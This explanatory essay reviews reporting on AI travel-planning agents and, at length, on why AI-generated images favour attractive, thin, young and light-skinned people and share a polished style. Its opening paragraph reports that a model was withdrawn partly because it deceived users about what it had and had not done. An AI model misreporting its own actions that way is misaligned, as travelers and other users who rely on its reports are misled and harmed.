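Dots stumbled in its launch demonstration, The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reported. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by the technology newsletter Platformer. A false report that a hotel room is booked would do more damage than a poor suggestion, because the traveler would stop looking for a room.

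According to the same summary, Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. That makes travel more than a convenient demonstration, since flights and hotel rooms are among the larger purchases people make online. It also gives Meta a financial interest in whether the user books at all.

### Travelers who use AI

About 58 percent of American travelers now use AI to plan trips, according to Phocuswright research cited in Afar's *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel*. In 2024 the marketing agency MMGY Global put the figure at 31 percent of "active leisure travelers", according to To Vima. The firms asked about different groups, so the difference is only a rough guide to growth. Neither figure shows how much of the planning people leave to the software.

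Afar also quotes Jungho Suh, a management professor, on a study that found AI travel plans error-free only 10 percent of the time. Hao and colleagues reported the same score for OpenAI's o1-preview on TravelPlanner. If the figure comes from their paper, it describes a 2024 model and is a poor guide to what travelers use now.

Nyce's 0.6 percent figure is outdated in the same way, as is the broader doubt about whether AI could plan a workable trip. The remark about marketing is less dated. More than two years later, *Meta reveals its AI agent* (Bell, 2026) introduced Muse with a headline about shopping, sending emails and planning trips. Nyce's knowledge of Los Angeles is still an unusual advantage, because people mostly ask for help with places they don't know.

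Even a travel expert can miss a chatbot's error in an unfamiliar place. Jay Stevens, who runs the tour operator Wayfairer Travel, had ChatGPT plan a ski trip to Japan to find out whether AI threatened his business. According to Travel Weekly's *The limits of artificial intelligence in travel planning*, ChatGPT was excellent at finding onsens, or hot-spring baths, but it misread a bus schedule and left him stranded.

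## Beauty and sameness in AI images, November 2023 to August 2024

The Atlantic's two articles on AI images are about tendencies, since a generated picture can't be wrong in the way that Nyce found Google's answer about Kenya to be. One is about why the people in these pictures are so good-looking, and the other is about why pictures from rival programs look so similar.

Nyce may not have written the earlier article, "AI Has a Hotness Problem". Schonauer quotes its introduction, in which a person in an AI image is "either drop-dead gorgeous or a wrinkled, bug-eyed freak". R/GA's *Santa Is a Smokeshow Now* gives the fullest account of the article's argument. The advertising agency used the page to show off its own improbably handsome AI Santas.

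Nyce's "Why Does AI Art Look Like That?" opens with the image generator that X launched in August 2024. Users promptly used it to make pictures of Donald Trump flying a plane toward the World Trade Center and Mickey Mouse holding an assault rifle. The scenes had little in common, but to Nyce they all looked like AI art, with saturated colors, dramatic lighting, beautiful people and surfaces "smoothed like frosting on a wedding cake". Experts gave her four possible explanations: the training data, the method of making the images, feedback from people, and decisions by the companies. They said several of these probably contributed.

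### Flattering training data

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and many of the pictures online are flattering. Ziv Epstein, a scientist at Stanford, told Nyce that the web's fantasy art and stock photography "trickles into the models themselves". R/GA points out in its account of the earlier article that people also tend to post the selfies in which they think they look best. Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, said rival programs might resemble one another because good datasets are scarce, so companies may train on the same ones.

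Both articles mention CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. LAION-5B, the other dataset Nyce names, has 5.8 billion captioned images. Training a generator once on both would use about one CelebA photograph for every 29,000 images from LAION, so CelebA can't explain much about the look of the images a large commercial program makes.

How developers select images from the larger dataset probably matters more. In a post also called *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, Sam Goree (2025) explains that Stable Diffusion was trained on a part of LAION selected for high "aesthetic" quality, based on users' ratings. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, told Nyce that most models use this kind of filter on both the training images and the finished pictures. He thought the filtering was "almost certainly a big part" of the pictures' ethereal quality.

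The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio makes a similar argument in the University of Cambridge's *Eyes wide shut*. A request for a "coffee shop", he explains, narrows some five billion training images down to between 5,000 and 400,000, and those are the ones that the most people have liked. (A generator doesn't look up pictures when someone types a request, but the pictures with matching captions have done most to shape what it draws.)

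Generated faces might be attractive even if the training data were less flattering. Lisa DeBruine, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, told The Atlantic that people generally prefer faces whose features are close to the average. According to R/GA, generators tend to combine faces into new ones that are more symmetrical and have fewer blemishes. Miller et al. (2023), in Psychological Science, also suggest that generators may exaggerate average features because they are biased toward whatever is most common in their training data.

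This explanation concerns proportions, such as the distance between the eyes. Averaging the pixels themselves produces a blur, and Isola told Nyce that blur had been the problem with image generators five years earlier. Miller's example is StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, so it is less clear how far the idea applies to programs such as Midjourney.

### Tuning toward the images people prefer

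After a generator has learned from its training data, developers often tune it toward pictures that people like. A common method works as follows:

1. People compare pictures and choose the ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second program, called a preference model or reward model, to predict those choices.
3. They adjust the generator so that its pictures get higher scores from the preference model.
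4. They may collect new choices and repeat the process.

Even a mild preference can have a large effect when developers repeat these steps. Suppose half of a generator's pictures are polished and half are plain, and each round multiplies the odds of a polished picture by 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 1.5 to 1 after one round, so 60 percent of the pictures are polished. After five rounds the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and about 88 percent of the pictures are polished. Real training is more complicated. A preference model scores many qualities at once, including whether the picture matches the request, and developers usually limit how far tuning can move a generator from where it started.

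AI images can come to look alike without a company choosing a look. Adobe executives Alexandru Costin and Zeke Koch told Nyce that the company does nothing to encourage a specific aesthetic. But R/GA reports, apparently from the earlier Atlantic article, that Adobe's Firefly learns from which images people download most. Both can be true, since if customers keep downloading sunsets, Firefly will produce a lot of them even if Adobe has no preference for sunsets.

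Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested how this works with faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four supposedly AI-generated faces and rate the attractiveness of each. Two faces in every set were actually photographs from a high-quality version of CelebA, and the researchers compared only these to rule out differences in how well a computer had drawn the faces. People still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when the instructions were only about image quality, though the effect was stronger when the instructions were about aesthetic preference.

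The researchers then altered 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 CelebA images and scored the results with five preference models. For four of the models, the attribute CelebA labels "attractive" tracked the score more closely than any other. The exception was ImageReward, whose developers had asked raters to judge fidelity, harmlessness and how well a picture matched its caption, with less emphasis on personal taste.

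Mannering and colleagues also asked generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used a preference model to steer the results. Without steering, PixArt-α produced unattractive faces as requested, with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With steering, the average rose to 0.87. Software trained on CelebA's labels measured attractiveness, so the scores reflect the taste of whoever labeled those celebrities. The generators were also public models, and companies may tune their commercial ones differently. But The Persistent quotes a Reddit user who had the same trouble with DALL-E, which kept producing a very attractive character despite detailed descriptions of an unattractive one.

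Nyce concluded that, under all four explanations, the look of AI art is "a reflection of our own human preferences, taken to an extreme". Mannering and colleagues' results support this for faces, but "our own" is too broad. Different groups choose the training data, rate the pictures and download them, and some of these groups are small. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told The Washington Post that "it's very few people making very subjective decisions". One of Nyce's explanations also doesn't depend on human preferences, because the method of generating images might smooth them regardless of what anyone likes.

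### Race, age and body size

Three claims about AI images each need their own evidence: that generated people are too attractive, that they are mostly white, young and thin, and that the images have little variety in artistic style. The first could be true without the second, and both could be true without the third.

The best-known test of who appears in AI pictures is The Washington Post's *What AI thinks a beautiful woman looks like* (2024). Its reporters gave the same prompts to Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion and randomly selected 50 pictures per prompt from each program. They recorded features such as body type and skin tone by hand, and at least two people reviewed each classification.

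Thin women appeared in 93 percent of the pictures for the prompt "normal woman", 100 percent for "beautiful woman", and 49 percent for "ugly woman". Midjourney's "normal" women were all thin, and 98 percent had light skin. Nearly 40 percent of the "normal" women had wrinkles or gray hair, while 2 percent of the "beautiful" women showed any visible sign of age. The "ugly" women often had abnormal facial structures, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion nearly always made them old. These results fit The Atlantic's division of AI people into the gorgeous and the freakish.

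The Post had no comparison group of real photographs, and its prompts asked for a "full length portrait photo", which may have steered the programs toward fashion photography. Delaney Thibodeau and colleagues at the University of Toronto used less loaded words, "female" and "male", but got similar results. According to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, their 120 pictures included no women over 40, no bald men and nobody with a physical disability. The University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body images* reports that the researchers used the same three programs as the Post.

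Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, analyzed a larger collection of 1,344 pictures from the same three programs. They looked at how often women appeared and how the programs portrayed them. The bias varied with the prompt and the program, so a percentage from one prompt doesn't reliably describe AI images in general.

Some of the imbalance comes from attempts to prevent other harms. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data and found that the program then generated fewer women, because so many of the women in the data had appeared in those images. It kept more of them for DALL-E 3. Nyce had raised the similar possibility that companies' efforts against bias might accidentally give pictures a particular look.

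OpenAI had also admitted in October 2023 that DALL-E was biased toward "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty". That partly answered the question of why the people in its images were beautiful, though the company gave Nyce no comment ten months later.

### Attractiveness

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) measured beauty directly in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, whereas the Post counted thin women and wrinkles. They tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Midjourney's version 8. Their main prompts asked for a person facing the camera and gave a race or nationality, sex and occupation, such as a Korean female pharmacist, but didn't mention looks.

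The researchers compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using software that predicts how attractive human raters would find a face. They also had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the pictures on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Pictures from each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures to compare averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

The software scores and human ratings differed on whether newer generators are more realistic. The attractiveness gap between Midjourney's faces and real ones shrank by more than half from version 6 to version 8 in the software scores, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in the human ratings. OpenAI's gap hardly changed, falling from 2.06 to 1.81 between two recent releases. Alvero and colleagues rely on the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces, which seems right, since the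 software is only meant to predict those ratings and did so only moderately well. The Atlantic's 2023 observation therefore still holds for the generators of 2026. Some of the gap may come from the photography, though, because most of the real photographs came from research collections and weren't professional portraits.

On both of the study's main automated measures of beauty, faces from prompts for White people also scored higher than faces from prompts for Black and Nigerian people in all 27 generators. The scoring software could itself favor White faces, so the researchers ran it on the photographs too. On one measure, the gap between White and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures, so bias in the software can't account for the whole difference. Because the prompts named a race, this result concerns how generators draw each group,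 not how often each group appears.

In a separate experiment, 570 American adults evaluated applicants for a customer service job. Some saw profiles with AI-generated faces mixed among those of real candidates, while others saw only real faces. People who had seen the AI faces advanced 72.5 percent of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4 percent in the group that hadn't. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers had picked unusually attractive AI faces, with an average rating of 5.75 against 2.99 for the real ones, so ordinary AI faces may have a smaller effect. The experiment also can't show whether the effect came from beauty or from something else about the AI faces, such as their polish.

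### A common style

The evidence that AI pictures share a style is weaker, because most of it is close observation. *The robotic school*, an article dated 2025 online but about events of spring 2023, reports the observations of Roland Meyer, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum. Many Midjourney pictures seemed to Meyer to "shine and sparkle, as if illuminated from within". They also set warm, earthy colors against metallic blues and greens.

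Meyer traced the glow to how generators handle light. Conventional graphics software can calculate how light from a given direction falls on an object. A generator instead relies on training images lit from many angles, so its lighting is closer to a painter's. The article links the colors to a fashion for teal and orange that spread from Instagram.

Another possible cause is diffusion, the method behind most current image generators. Developers add random noise to real images and train a model to remove it. (Nyce's article says the models also learn to add the noise, but Goree's explanation makes clear that developers do that.) To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Goree thinks this explains the sleek, too-perfect surfaces, because the model treats small imperfections in texture as noise and removes them. Isola was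 more cautious, telling Nyce that some kind of technical bias was possible but that researchers hadn't worked out what it was.

Goree does offer some measurements from GenImage, a 2023 collection of generated and real pictures. The Midjourney pictures had less fine texture than real photographs. When Goree averaged them pixel by pixel, the top third of the result was blue around the edges, as if many of the pictures followed the "rule of thirds" that beginning photographers learn. The averages for real photographs and for Stable Diffusion didn't show this pattern. This is good evidence that Midjourney had its own look, but it counts slightly against Nyce's premise that rival programs make the same kind of picture. A better test would give the same prompts to several programs and human artists, then measure whether the programs' pictures resemble one another more than the artists' do.

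Preference tuning could still push programs toward a common style, since many developers use the same preference models. Mannering and colleagues cite research by Guo and others that found these models give lower scores to abstract art and to faces with negative expressions. Something similar happened without AI in the 1990s. The artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid surveyed public taste in 14 countries and made pictures to match, and nearly everyone wanted a banal landscape in a 19th-century style.

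David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, rejects the idea of a single AI style. "The look of our images has radically changed five times" in 12 months, he said in *The robotic school*, adding that "People want diversity." He said this in 2023, before either Atlantic article, so he wasn't responding to Nyce, and Midjourney didn't answer the questions she sent. Holz would know how often his product changed. But Nyce was comparing pictures made at about the same time, and a program that changes its look every ten weeks can still give all its users the same look in any given week.

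### Whether users can change the look

Nyce reported that users could avoid the usual style by making specific requests, such as a dog riding a horse "in the style of Andy Warhol". On this view, the common look is a default that most people see because they type short prompts. Changing it can take a lot of work. The designer Nick St. Pierre needed hundreds of attempts, and a prompt full of instructions about film stock and flaming debris, to get one convincing still from an imaginary 1990s action movie.

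Naming an artist doesn't always work either. Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?* shows what three leading generators made in 2024 when asked for a photograph by Dorothea Lange, who documented rural poverty during the Great Depression. The anatomy was nearly flawless, but the pictures hardly resembled Lange's. Another AI picture in the essay came much closer to her style, though it had garbled fingers and too many hands.

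Image generators can also fail to produce the facial features a user requests. When the Post asked for women with wide noses, 20 percent of the pictures showed one that looked realistic, 36 percent didn't show one and 44 percent looked unnatural. Midjourney produced single-fold eyelids, which are common among people of Asian descent, in only 2 percent of its pictures when they were requested. Because these requests were already clear, a user can't fix the problem by writing a clearer prompt.

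Developers have more control. Mannering and colleagues adjusted the scores from one preference model to remove the advantage it gave attractive faces. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They didn't retrain the generator with the adjusted scores, so it is unknown how much plainer its people would become. Companies may also have little reason to retrain their generators this way if customers prefer the more beautiful people.

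Nyce ended by suggesting that AI art might someday lose its cartoonish look and "start to slip past us unnoticed". Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, had told her that newer models were already meant to move away from that look. Two years later, the people who rated faces for Alvero and colleagues could still generally tell generated faces from photographs.
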